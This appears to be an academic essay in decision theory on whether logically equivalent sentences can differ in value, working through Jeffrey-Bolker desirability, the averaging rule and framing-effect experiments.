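# Preferences over sentences: when logically equivalent descriptions differ in value

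## Worlds, propositions and sentences as objects of preference

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences and choices should fit with its beliefs and with one another. Most versions assign value to ways the world could be, so rewording a description cannot change the value of what it describes. A theory of preferences over sentences allows the value to change with the wording. Suppose a driving school could print either "No learner who pays the fee fails the test" or "No learner who fails the test pays the fee" on its leaflet. A customer might reasonably prefer the second rule, which sounds like a promise not to charge for bad teaching, to the first, which sounds like an offer to bribe the examiner. But both sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, those in which nobody both pays and fails, so the customer is ranking one arrangement above itself.

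Pairs like this occur in ordinary life. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), a job applicant may hear either that she has a 40% chance of succeeding or that she has a 60% chance of failing. These descriptions are equivalent, but research on framing effects, which goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, shows that people more readily expect a good outcome after hearing the first. A decision theorist can accept this evidence and reply that these people are making a mistake. But Mahtani (2017), in *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1*, wrote that she might be very confident that John likes Mary and not at all sure of some convoluted claim that is logically equivalent to it. Arguably, even a rational person can be in this position, with preferences as well as with degrees of belief. If so, a theory that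 can't represent such a person fails to cover some rational beliefs and preferences.

### Kinds of equivalence

Two sentences are *logically equivalent* when logic alone guarantees that they are both true or both false, as with the two rules on the leaflet. A *possible world* is an abstract representation of how things are or could be, and philosophers usually take it to settle every question of fact. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same possible worlds, but so are some sentences that are not logically equivalent. One of Mahtani's examples pairs "George Orwell is an author" with "Eric Blair is an author". Since Orwell was Blair, both sentences are true in the same worlds, but a reader who has never heard of the pen name could not work that out by logic.

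A way of treating sentences is *intensional* if it treats alike any two sentences that are true in the same possible worlds, and *hyperintensional* if it can treat such a pair differently. The usual test is substitution. "It is necessary that ..." is intensional, because replacing the sentence in the gap with another that is true in the same worlds never turns a truth into a falsehood. "Ann knows that ..." seems to fail the test, and decision theorists have to settle whether "Ann would prefer that ..." may fail it too. When Cresswell introduced the word "hyperintensional" in 1975, he had in mind positions in a sentence where even logical equivalents can't always be substituted for each other. Philosophers now use it for every kind of necessary equivalence, including the Orwell kind. Cresswell's narrower case is the awkward one for decision theory, because someone who ranks one leaflet rule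 above the other has all the facts she needs and has not put them together, whereas someone who ranks the Orwell sentence above the Blair sentence lacks a fact.

### What preferences could be about

The objects of preference, the things an agent ranks, could be *sets of possible worlds*. On this view, a sentence matters only through the proposition it expresses, which is the set of worlds where the sentence is true. "And" takes the overlap of two sets, "or" merges them, and "not" takes the worlds outside a set. For a single learner, Ann, who either pays or doesn't and either fails or doesn't, there are four kinds of world. Applied to Ann, both leaflet rules exclude the worlds where she pays and fails, and keep the other three kinds. A value function on sets of worlds must therefore give both rules the same number, because its input is the same set in each case.

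The objects of preference can also be elements of a *Boolean algebra* of propositions, which need not mention worlds. A Boolean algebra is a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not": if A and B belong to it, so do "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". The laws of classical logic hold in it as identities, so "A and B" is the same element as "B and A", and "not not A" and "A and (B or not B)" are both the same element as A. Every *tautology* (a sentence true by logic alone) expresses the top element of the algebra, and every contradiction expresses the bottom element. Sets of worlds form a Boolean algebra, but the elements may also be propositions about which the theory assumes nothing except how they combine.

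The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), defined preferences on such an algebra, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem about them. The theorem requires an *atomless* algebra, one in which every element divides into finer ones. "It rains" splits into rain with a coin landing heads and rain with the coin landing tails, a second toss splits each of these again, and so on without end. A complete world would correspond to an element that no further question could divide, and an atomless algebra has no such element. Marshall Stone's theorem lets mathematicians construct world-like points from any Boolean algebra, but the agent need not have any attitude to them. Jeffrey and Bolker therefore don't need worlds as objects of preference.

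Giving up worlds reduces the amount of detail an agent must be able to imagine, but it does not by itself make value hyperintensional, that is, able to differ between logically equivalent sentences. As Skyrms (1990) described Jeffrey's algebra in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, its elements are propositions and its operations are truth functions, so the truth or falsity of a compound depends only on the truth or falsity of its parts. Logically equivalent sentences still express the same element, which has only one value. This matters for Abram Demski's case for valuing events instead of worlds, because going from events to sentences takes a further step.

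That step is to let preferences apply to *sentences* themselves, as strings of words or symbols that follow rules of grammar. Writing "and" between two sentences gives another sentence, so sentences too are closed under the connectives. But "A and B" and "B and A" remain different sentences, because they begin with different letters. Two simple, unrelated sentences generate sixteen propositions, one for each subset of the four combinations of truth and falsity, but infinitely many sentences, because one can always add another "not not" in front. A value function on sentences may assign a different number to each of them. If it assigns equal numbers to all equivalent sentences, it carries no more information than a value function on the algebra. Logicians pass from sentences to an algebra by treating each class of provably equivalent sentences as one element.

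Objects of preference could also be finer-grained than the propositions in the algebra but coarser than sentences. Mahtani mentions structured entities as a further option, and other philosophers distinguish propositions partly by their topic. How finely the objects of preference need to be distinguished is a separate question.

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Neither of the two best-known theories of choice under uncertainty goes as far as sentences, though they disagree about nearly everything else concerning the objects of preference. Leonard Savage published his theory in 1954. He kept three kinds of thing apart: *states*, which are features of the world outside the agent's control, *outcomes*, which are what the agent cares about, and *acts*, which link them. Formally an act f is a function that assigns an outcome f(s) to each state s, and the agent's preferences are over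 acts. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there is a probability function P on states and a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks acts by their expected utility:

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a stroll. Without an umbrella, the stroll is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable and wet if it rains, while with an umbrella it is comfortable in either case. Savage's theorem also requires the agent to rank every other function from states to outcomes, including one that nobody could choose, which yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

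Savage's acts are functions from states to outcomes, so two descriptions that give the same result in every state describe the same act. For example, a bet that pays £10 unless Ann pays the fee and fails is the same act as a bet that pays £10 if Ann passes or does not pay the fee. Wording makes no difference to his events either, because events, the things to which the agent assigns probability, are sets of states. They form a Boolean algebra, as Gaifman and Liu (2018) set out in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*.

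The usual complaint about Savage's framework is that it asks too much of anyone describing a real decision, which is a separate problem from wording. Bradley (2015) made this complaint in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy health insurance, and the outcomes are incomes and the states are good or poor health. Savage requires the value of an income to be independent of the state, but it probably isn't, since a sick person may have to pay for services she could otherwise do herself. He also requires the probabilities of states not to depend on the act, but having insurance may make the buyer less careful and so change the probability of good health. Adding detail to the outcomes and states can fix the description, but the more detailed the outcomes, the stranger the functions from states to outcomes that the agent has to rank. For example, if "I drink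 lemonade this weekend in hot weather" is an outcome, some act must yield it in a state where the weather is cold.

Jeffrey replaced the separate categories of states, outcomes and acts with propositions in a single algebra. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Each proposition with a probability above zero has a *desirability*, which measures how good it would be for the proposition to be true, given what the agent believes. It can be thought of as the value of a piece of news. The agent never has to rank hot-weather lemonade on a cold day, because that conjunction has probability zero.

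### The averaging rule

What ties desirabilities together is the *averaging rule*: the desirability of "A or B", for incompatible A and B, is the average of their desirabilities weighted by probability. In symbols,

Des(A or B) = [P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose that A has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and that B has probability 0.2 and desirability 0. The top line comes to 3 and the bottom line to 0.5, so "A or B" has desirability 6. Newcomers tend to forget the division. Without it the answer would be 3, but that figure also counts the half of the probability on which neither A nor B is true, and the question is how good it would be if one of them were true. On that supposition A has probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and B has probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 is 6. The same reasoning covers a proposition p that divides into any finite number of incompatible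 parts p₁, ..., pₙ:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of the part given that p is true.

It follows that "A or B" is never better than both A and B, nor worse than both, and that desirability depends on the agent's beliefs. If the probability of B rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the other numbers stay the same, the desirability of "A or B" falls from 6 to about 3.3. A and B are each as desirable as before, but the agent now thinks that, if one of them is true, it is probably B.

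Bolker derived probabilities and desirabilities from preferences. Under his averaging axiom, if p and q are incompatible, "p or q" ranks between them, or level with both if they are equally good. His other distinctive axiom, Impartiality, in effect tests whether two equally good propositions are also equally probable, by checking whether mixing in a better or worse alternative makes the same difference to each. Jeffrey admitted that Impartiality was included because the proof needed it. Given these axioms, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, and a suitable atomless algebra, the agent's preferences can be represented by a probability function and a desirability function. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presented this existence theorem together with a uniqueness theorem. The uniqueness result is weaker than Savage's, whose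 axioms fix a single probability function, because two probability functions can represent the same preferences under Bolker's axioms and still disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) compared the two frameworks by two standards derived from the idea that an agent is part of the physical world. A model should be *rich* enough to represent every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about herself, and *austere* enough to leave out whatever she takes to be impossible. They argued that Savage's framework fails both standards. Because it separates acts from states, the agent has no probability for "I will choose this act", and she has to rank functions on which, say, rain brings nuclear war and dry weather brings an alien attack. Jeffrey and Bolker's single algebra does better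 on both standards.

A defender of Savage might reply, with some justification, that the choice between his theory and Jeffrey's is not settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu recovered essentially Savage's result while assuming only two distinct constant acts, meaning acts with the same outcome in every state. This somewhat weakens the complaint about absurd functions. Herrmann and colleagues also count it in Jeffrey's favour that his theory assigns probabilities to one's own acts. The philosopher Isaac Levi considered this a fault, although James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended such probabilities.

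Preferences over sentences raise a more basic problem, because a Boolean algebra cannot be rich enough to cover every sentence that an agent can understand and care about. An agent can understand a sentence, and hope that it is true, without realising that it is a contradiction. In Jeffrey's theory every contradiction expresses the bottom element of the algebra, which has no desirability at all.

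### Logical omniscience and logical uncertainty

*Logical omniscience* is the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. It follows from the standard possible-worlds model of knowledge, on which an agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds it has not ruled out. If A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is, so anyone who knows A also knows B. If the basic axioms of arithmetic entail Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes, then anyone who knew the axioms would know the conjecture. But a person can clearly know the axioms without knowing the conjecture. Reading "knows" as "is committed to" avoids this result but leaves knowledge itself without a theory. Bradley counts logical omniscience among the assumptions of Bayesian decision theory, which includes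 both Savage's and Jeffrey's theories, and regards it as unrealistic for human decision makers.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about claims that logic or mathematics already settles, such as the value of a remote digit of pi. Before anyone has computed the digit, a sensible person would give "The digit is 7" a probability of about one in ten. This probability is impossible if propositions are sets of worlds, because the digit is the same in every possible world. The sentence therefore expresses either the set of all worlds, which has probability 1, or the empty set, which has probability 0. An algebra that treats mathematically equivalent sentences as one proposition has the same problem, with its top and bottom elements in place of the two sets. The problem affects values as well as beliefs. Someone who holds a ticket that pays out if the digit is 7 has good reason to hope that it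 is, but in such an algebra what she hopes for is either trivial or impossible.

A value function on sentences could represent the preferences of the ticket-holder before the computation and of the driving school's customer before she spots the equivalence. It could even represent someone who still prefers one wording after seeing a proof that the two are equivalent. But in the algebra of propositions, redescribing an option cannot change its value, and both Bolker's theorem and the usual form of the averaging rule depend on treating equivalent descriptions as one proposition. A theory that lets equivalent sentences differ in value has to give up some of this structure, and the remaining questions are how much it can keep and whether the gain is worth the loss.

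## Why the averaging rule gives equivalent sentences the same value

Let P give each sentence a probability, and let D give each sentence a desirability. (Des, in the previous section, applied to propositions.) P follows the usual laws: every tautology has probability 1, and for incompatible X and Y the probability of "X or Y" is P(X) + P(Y). D follows the averaging rule, which now applies to any sentence made of two incompatible sentences joined by "or". Although none of these rules involves equivalence, D can no longer give equivalent sentences different values once we add an assumption that looks harmless, that all tautologies are equally desirable.

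### The derivation

Let A and A* be any two equivalent sentences. For example, A could be "No learner who fails the test pays the fee" and A* "No learner who pays the fee fails the test". Now form two disjunctions:

T₁ = A or not-A*

T₂ = A* or not-A*

T₂ is plainly a tautology. T₁ is one too, because A is true whenever A* is. The two parts of T₂ are incompatible, and so are the two parts of T₁, because A cannot be true while A* is false. The laws of probability therefore give

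1 = P(T₁) = P(A) + P(not-A*)

1 = P(T₂) = P(A*) + P(not-A*)

It follows that P(A) = P(A*). Call this number p, so that not-A* has probability 1 − p. In both disjunctions the probabilities of the parts add up to 1, so the averaging rule needs no division:

D(T₁) = p · D(A) + (1 − p) · D(not-A*)

D(T₂) = p · D(A*) + (1 − p) · D(not-A*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes not-A*:

D(T₁) − D(T₂) = p · [D(A) − D(A*)]

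If all tautologies are equally desirable, the left side is zero. Then D(A) = D(A*) whenever p is above 0. (If p is 1, not-A* has probability zero and its term drops out, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

Without the assumption about tautologies, the same line says how far apart A and A* can be:

D(A) − D(A*) = [D(T₁) − D(T₂)] / p

Suppose the driving school's customer thinks it 20% likely that the school keeps to the rule. Let D(A) = 10, D(A*) = 5 and D(not-A*) = 0. Then T₁ has desirability 0.2 × 10 = 2 and T₂ has desirability 0.2 × 5 = 1. Dividing the difference of 1 between the tautologies by 0.2 gives the difference of 5 between A and A*. Because of this division by p, a small difference between tautologies allows a large difference between equivalent sentences that are improbable. If no two tautologies differ by more than 0.01, equivalent sentences can differ by at most 0.05 when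 their probability is 0.2, but by as much as 10 when it is 0.001.

### What averaging constrains if tautologies can differ

If tautologies can differ in value, the averaging rule constrains only exclusive disjunctions, meaning sentences of the form "X or Y" with X and Y incompatible. Given any probability function, we can assign any desirabilities to the sentences with probability above zero that are not exclusive disjunctions (simple sentences, negations, conjunctions, and disjunctions whose parts are compatible). We then calculate the desirability of each exclusive disjunction from its two parts, working from the shortest to the longest so that the parts already have values. A part with probability zero has no weight. Because brackets leave only one way to divide each sentence into parts, no sentence receives two values, and the averaging rule holds throughout.

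A few pairs of equivalent sentences still have the same value. If X and Y are incompatible, "X or Y" has the same value as "Y or X", because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But "A" and "not not A" can have any two values, and so can "A and B" and "B and A". These differences also affect longer sentences. If C is incompatible with both leaflet rules and has probability 0.3 and desirability 0, then "A or C" has desirability 2/0.5 = 4, while "A* or C" has desirability 1/0.5 = 2.

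More seriously, the rule no longer connects a sentence with the different ways it could be true. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) illustrates this connection for propositions. "I have a refreshing swim with friends" is the same proposition as "I swim and get cramp, or I swim and don't get cramp". Suppose a swim brings cramp one time in ten, and is worth −20 with cramp and 10 without it. Then the swim is worth 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7. If D applies to sentences, only the long disjunction has to be worth 7, and the short sentence could be worth 100 or −100. The agent's opinion about cramp would then not affect whether she hopes to swim.

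In its usual form, the averaging rule applies to every sentence that is equivalent to an exclusive disjunction. This gives equivalent sentences the same value, even without a separate assumption about tautologies. If A and A* are equivalent, then both are equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not-B)", so both must take its value.

Some cases that look like counterexamples don't require any change to the rule. In *Accounting for Framing-Effects* (2005), Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud built on the psychologist Craig McKenzie's idea that a hearer who knows the speaker could have used another wording draws conclusions from the one chosen. The customer may suspect that a school which prints A* is hinting at a bribe. "The school printed A" and "The school printed A*" are not equivalent, so Jeffrey's theory already allows them to differ in desirability. In *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality*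 (2009), Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud argued that framing effects are justified when the choice of wording carries information relevant to the decision. This explanation probably covers many real leaflets, but it doesn't cover a customer who ranks the rules themselves differently, whoever printed them. A theory that allows for her preferences has to let tautologies differ in value, restrict the averaging rule or give it up.

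### Letting tautologies differ in value

Jeffrey gave every tautology a desirability of zero. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that good news then has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. A tautology is no news, so zero is a natural value for it. Schwarz adds that the choice of zero is only a matter of scale, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a change of scale cannot give the same value to tautologies whose values differ. Subtracting 1 from every value in the leaflet example changes the two tautologies' values from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0, which still differ. The derivation needs all tautologies to have the same value, whatever that value is.

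The shared value can change over time. In Schwarz's example, two equally probable worlds are worth +1 and −1, so a tautology is worth 0. If the agent learns that she is in the worse world and the values of the worlds stay fixed, every tautology is then worth −1. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, prefers a scale of this kind, on which the value of "A or not-A" shows how well off the agent is after acting. But on these scales all tautologies still have the same value at any given time, whereas the leaflet example requires two tautologies to differ in value at the same time.

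The derivation assumes that every tautology has probability 1, and equivalent sentences can differ in value when that assumption fails. Suppose that T is a tautology too complicated for anyone to have recognised as one. A mathematician gives it probability 0.5, and she values its truth at 10 and its falsity at 0. The averaging rule gives "T or not-T" a desirability of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while T is worth 10, so the two tautologies differ in value even though the rule holds. Once she has a proof, T has probability 1, and the same calculation makes "T or not-T" worth 10 as well. The proof is good news because it raises her prospects from 5 to 10.

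Jeffrey dealt with a puzzle about acts in much the same way. Joyce reports the complaint that an agent who is certain to choose her favourite act must value it no more than a tautology, as though making up her mind had destroyed her preference. Jeffrey replied by distinguishing her desirabilities before she made up her mind from those afterwards, with the good news being the change from one to the other.

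The value of new theorems gives the customer in the leaflet example no reason to set one of T₁ and T₂ at 2 and the other at 1, because she is already certain of both. The theorem example supports only giving unproved tautologies a probability below 1, which is a change to P.

A and A* are true in exactly the same circumstances, so an agent who knows this should expect the same value from both. Someone could instead interpret D as measuring how attractive a state of affairs is under a description, rather than the value of news. That interpretation is consistent, but it removes the reason for averaging, which was to find the value to expect if a disjunction is true.

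In *Framing-Effects*, Bourgeois-Gironde considers people who see that two descriptions are equivalent but still don't treat them as interchangeable when they choose. He proposes a new axiom to block the substitution of equivalent sentences where an agent assigns utilities. Because any two tautologies are equivalent, a general ban on substitution would again allow them to differ in value. If the ban made an exception for tautologies, we could still derive that A and A* have the same value, because the derivation uses only the equal values of T₁ and T₂ and never substitutes A* for A.

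### Averaging only over recognised incompatibilities

Before she spots the equivalence, the customer knows that A* and not-A* can't both be true, because one is the negation of the other, but she doesn't yet know this about A and not-A*. If the averaging rule applies only to sentences the agent recognises as incompatible, it applies to T₂ but not to T₁. The derivation then loses one of its two equations, so D(A) can be 10 and D(A*) can be 5 even if all tautologies are equally desirable.

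Her other values must still satisfy the averaging rule. Suppose she recognises every incompatibility between a sentence and its negation, gives both rules probability 0.2 and values every tautology at 1. "A* or not-A*" is worth 1, as required, because 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. For "A or not-A" to be worth 1 as well, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × D(not-A) must equal 1, so D(not-A) must be −1.25. She therefore thinks it better for the school to keep rule A than rule A*, and worse for it to break rule A than rule A*. This is reasonable for someone who thinks the school is making two different promises. Once she sees that A and not-A* are incompatible, the full derivation applies and she has to revise her values.

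I think this is the most natural way to treat someone who has missed an equivalence, but it requires the customer's probabilities to depend on what she has recognised too. If P still followed all the laws of logic, she would be certain of T₁ and would give "A and not-A*" probability zero, and it would be odd for her to ignore this when assigning values. Instead, she may, for instance, give some probability to the school's keeping A while breaking A*.

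The theory then needs an account of recognition. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four. One lists the sentences the agent is aware of, and another adds *impossible worlds*, descriptions of how things might be that break the laws of logic. For simple sentences without probabilities, all four can describe the same agents, provided an agent may regard no world as possible. But an agent must assign probability to at least one world, and once probabilities are included, the approaches can differ considerably in what they can express. Halpern and Pucella suggest that impossible worlds may be particularly suited to describing how things look to the agent. This matters because a theory of value for such an agent has to use her probabilities.

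Restricting the rule in this way doesn't help someone who has read the proof, understood it and still prefers A, because she recognises all the incompatibilities in the derivation. To allow her preference, the theory must either let tautologies differ in value or give up averaging.

### Giving up averaging

Broome points out that Bolker's averaging axiom is much weaker than the independence axiom of other decision theories, because independence covers mixtures with any probabilities, while averaging uses only the probabilities that the agent actually gives A and B. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, criticize the Bolker-Jeffrey theory but regard the axiom as a form of dominance, the least controversial part of Savage's main postulate. An agent who violated the axiom might be more pleased to hear "I won either the car or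 the holiday" than to hear which one she had won, whichever it was.

One can give up the numerical rule and keep Bolker's comparative axiom, which ranks an exclusive disjunction strictly between its parts unless they are equally good. In the leaflet example, both tautologies can then be worth 1, since 1 lies between 10 and 0 and also between 5 and 0. Equivalent sentences can therefore differ in value even when all tautologies have the same value.

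The comparisons still impose a limit. If A* is better than a tautology, then not-A* must be worse than one, because T₂ lies between them. T₁ is as good as T₂, so it is better than not-A*. T₁ must also lie between A and not-A*, so A must be better than a tautology too. The same argument works in reverse for bad news. Equivalent sentences must therefore be all good news, all bad news or all neutral, but those that are good or bad news can differ in how good or bad they are. Someone can find one wording of a promise more appealing than another within this limit, but can't welcome the promise in one wording and dread it in the other.

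The comparative axiom alone does not make probabilities determine the value of a disjunction. If "X or Y" is true and Y is 99% likely to be the true part, a sensible agent values the disjunction about as much as she values Y, but the axiom would also let her value it about as much as she values X. In Bolker's theorem, the weights come from combining this axiom with Impartiality and the other conditions. Broome accepts that the usual explanation of Impartiality already presupposes weighted averaging, but he finds the same fault in Savage's corresponding postulate.

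A theory without averaging can still have a logic. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün 2025) develops a logic in which someone may intend one thing without intending everything logically equivalent to it. What she intends depends on the decision problem she faces. The paper gives a complete set of axioms for this logic, so the attitude is precise enough to reason about. But intention doesn't come in degrees, so the logic avoids the difficulty that arises when values have to balance against probabilities.

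### What Bolker's theorem requires

So far P and D have simply been given. Bolker's theorem derives both functions from preferences, and Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, indicates their form in the title. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability measure P and a second measure ν, which can be negative, such that the agent ranks propositions by the quotient

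Des(A) = ν(A) / P(A)

ν(A) is the desirability of A multiplied by its probability. Both measures are additive: their value for "A or B", with A and B incompatible, is the sum of their values for A and for B. Dividing one sum by the other gives the averaging rule.

A proposition of probability zero would make the quotient meaningless, but the averaging axiom already excludes every such proposition except the contradiction. Broome explains that if B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A, whereas the axiom places it strictly between A and B when A is better. The condition "p above 0" in the derivation therefore adds no further restriction to Bolker's theory. Mongin and Baccelli consider the exclusion a serious drawback, because game theory and theories of choice over time need events of probability zero.

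The shared value of tautologies also has a role in Bolker's uniqueness theorem. Set the tautology at 0. Then another pair of functions P′ and Des′ represents the same preferences exactly when, for some positive number a and some number c that keeps c · Des(A) + 1 above zero for every A,

P′(A) = P(A) · [c · Des(A) + 1]

Des′(A) = a · Des(A) / [c · Des(A) + 1]

Suppose A has probability 0.2 and desirability 4, and not-A has probability 0.8 and desirability −1. With a = 1 and c = 0.1, their probabilities become 0.28 and 0.72, and their desirabilities become about 2.86 and −1.11. The average desirability is still 0. We cannot tell from preferences alone which set of numbers describes the agent. But if a proposition is as good as a tautology, its desirability is 0 and its probability is the same in every representation. If tautologies differed in value, there would be no single level of desirability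 at which preferences fixed probabilities.

The theorem also requires the Boolean algebra of propositions to be atomless, meaning that it has no indivisible elements, and *complete*. In Broome's definition, a complete algebra contains the disjunction of every set of mutually incompatible propositions, even if the set is infinite. Mongin and Baccelli note a tension between these conditions. The easiest way to make an algebra complete is to include every set of worlds, but then the sets with only one world are atoms.

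The measurable subsets of a line one unit long satisfy both conditions, if two subsets that differ only by a set of length zero count as the same. A single point has length zero, so it counts as the empty set and is not an atom. Each point can stand for an infinite sequence of coin tosses. "The first toss lands heads" then corresponds to one half of the line, and a sentence about the first three tosses to some of its eighths.

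Sentences do not form a complete algebra, even after we merge equivalent ones. Sentences are finite strings, so in a countable language, such as English or any ordinary formal language, we can arrange them in a single infinite list. Merging can only shorten it. Now consider the sentences "The first head comes on toss 1", "The first head comes on toss 2" and so on. They are mutually incompatible, and a complete algebra must contain a disjunction for every selection from them, including the even-numbered ones, the primes, and selections that follow no pattern. Different selections give different disjunctions, because if only one of two selections includes toss 7, a first head on toss 7 makes only that selection's disjunction true. Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every selection from an infinite collection, so a complete algebra would need more elements than the language has sentences.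 With a richer vocabulary, we could express "an even-numbered toss" or "a prime-numbered toss", but as long as the language is countable, almost all selections will have no corresponding sentence.

Theorists can relax the structural conditions somewhat. According to Mongin and Baccelli, Zoltan Domotor proved a version of the theorem for finite algebras in 1978, and Nicolas Gravel, Thierry Marchant and Arunava Sen proved another in 2018. Every finite algebra is complete, but these versions don't establish how far preferences determine the two functions. Joyce instead defends Bolker's structural axioms as requiring only that an agent's preferences could be extended to a richer set, not that she has extended them. On this view, the merged sentences about coin tosses only need to fit within the larger algebra of subsets of the line.

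But neither approach works for an agent who values equivalent sentences differently. These theorems apply only after we merge equivalent sentences into a single proposition, which must have one place in the agent's ranking. If she values A at 10 and the equivalent sentence A* at 5, the proposition has no single place in her ranking.

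## Differences in value that end with a proof, and differences that survive it

The driving school's customer values rule A at 10 and the equivalent rule A* at 5. Suppose a friend takes her through the proof that the school can't keep one rule while breaking the other. She might then give both rules the same value, or she might accept the proof and still prefer A. Her original values could be the same in both cases, but in the first she had overlooked the equivalence, while in the second she cares about the wording itself.

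We can apply the same test to any difference in value between equivalent sentences by asking whether it would remain if the agent learned, without effort or expense, that the sentences are equivalent. A *belief-based difference* would disappear, while an *outright difference* would remain. We leave out effort and expense because someone may sensibly decide that a proof isn't worth finding, and that decision doesn't show what she would prefer if she had it. The customer's difference is belief-based if she would value both rules equally after the proof, whether at 10, at 5 or at some other number.

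Learning that two sentences are equivalent has to include taking the equivalence into account. A surgeon knows that if 90 patients in 100 survive an operation, then 10 die, but she may not think of the deaths when someone tells her about the survivors. The philosophers Francesco Berto and Aybüke Özgün base a logic of framing on this gap between what people have in mind and what they merely remember. If her preference disappears once she considers both descriptions together, it counts as belief-based under the test, even though she knew the relevant fact all along. A theory of belief-based differences therefore does not cover someone who has considered both descriptions and still prefers one. The economist Barton Lipman's model of choice, for example, covers only equivalences that the agent has not recognised.

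### Preferences that only look outright

Some preferences survive the proof but are not differences in value between equivalent sentences. For example, a customer who takes the printed wording as a hint at a bribe will still suspect the school after the proof, because she is judging its choice of words. We can test whether she also ranks the rules themselves by removing that evidence. If she learned that the school had written both sentences on slips of paper and drawn one from a hat, the wording on the leaflet would not be evidence of the school's intentions, and a preference based on those intentions should disappear.

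The words can also be part of the outcome. Suppose a family is choosing between two inscriptions for a headstone, "Nobody who knew her disliked her" and "Nobody who disliked her knew her". These are logically equivalent, since each rules out only a person who both knew and disliked her. The family can see this and still have a good reason to choose the first, because visitors will read the words for decades. They would still care which inscription they got if it were drawn from a hat. But their preference is between two stones, and "The stone carries the first sentence" and "The stone carries the second sentence" are true in different worlds, so Savage's and Jeffrey's theories can both represent it. A difference in value is outright only if it would also remain when the wording is no evidence about anyone and nobody will read or hear it.

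### What the framing experiments found

The best-known evidence that people value equivalent descriptions differently comes from experiments on framing. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that rational choice requires preferences not to reverse with changes of frame, and they described a problem in which people's preferences did reverse. As Grüne-Yanoff reports in *Framing* (2016), participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme,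 although its result was the same as that of the first group's certain programme.

The two groups contained different people, so no participant contradicted herself. But if the groups were alike, 72% of the people in them would choose the certain programme in the first wording and 78% would choose the gamble in the second. These percentages add up to 150%, so at least half would do both.

Later studies have confirmed that framing effects exist, but not that they are all the same effect. Grüne-Yanoff cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, which drew 230 effect sizes from 136 research reports and supported the framing effect overall. But Kühberger thought the data were too varied for anyone to speak of "the framing effect". The size of the effect varies with details of the experiment, such as whether both options are risky or one is free of risk, as in the disease problem. It also varies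 with whether the experiment compares the choices of different people or one person's choices in two situations.

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, set out the figures that participants saw for every 100 patients:

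| | After the treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, survival frame | 90 alive | 68 alive | 34 alive |
| Surgery, mortality frame | 10 dead | 32 dead | 66 dead |
| Radiation, survival frame | 100 alive | 77 alive | 22 alive |
| Radiation, mortality frame | 0 dead | 23 dead | 78 dead |

Blume and colleagues report that 18% preferred radiation in the survival frame and 44% in the mortality frame. McNeil and colleagues found that surgery was more attractive in the survival frame in all three populations, including the physicians, who almost certainly knew that if 68 of 100 patients are alive, 32 have died. They also varied whether participants knew which treatment was which, and whether the data were life expectancies or probabilities. Those changes affected choices too, but they changed the information as well as the wording, so only the comparison between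 the survival and mortality frames bears on equivalent descriptions.

Surgery is the riskier treatment at the start, since a tenth of patients do not survive it. Describing the outcomes in terms of survival made people more willing to accept this immediate risk, whereas describing them as lives saved in the disease problem made people avoid the gamble. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) therefore calls the result a reverse pattern. A positive description does not always make people more cautious. One explanation for the result is that the difference between 10 deaths and none looks larger than the difference between 90 survivors and 100.

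Rewording can also affect what people will pay. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that rewording led consumers to make hypothetical insurance choices that violated basic laws of probability and value. For example, a policy for any hospital stay covers every stay that a policy for disease or accident would. But the words "disease" and "accident" bring particular misfortunes to mind, and a buyer who then thinks a claim more likely may offer more for the narrower policy. This mistake about probability should end when she notices that the broader policy covers everything the narrower one does. Johnson and colleagues found distortions in how people perceived risk, and they took examples from insurance markets to suggest that the same effects occur in real purchases.

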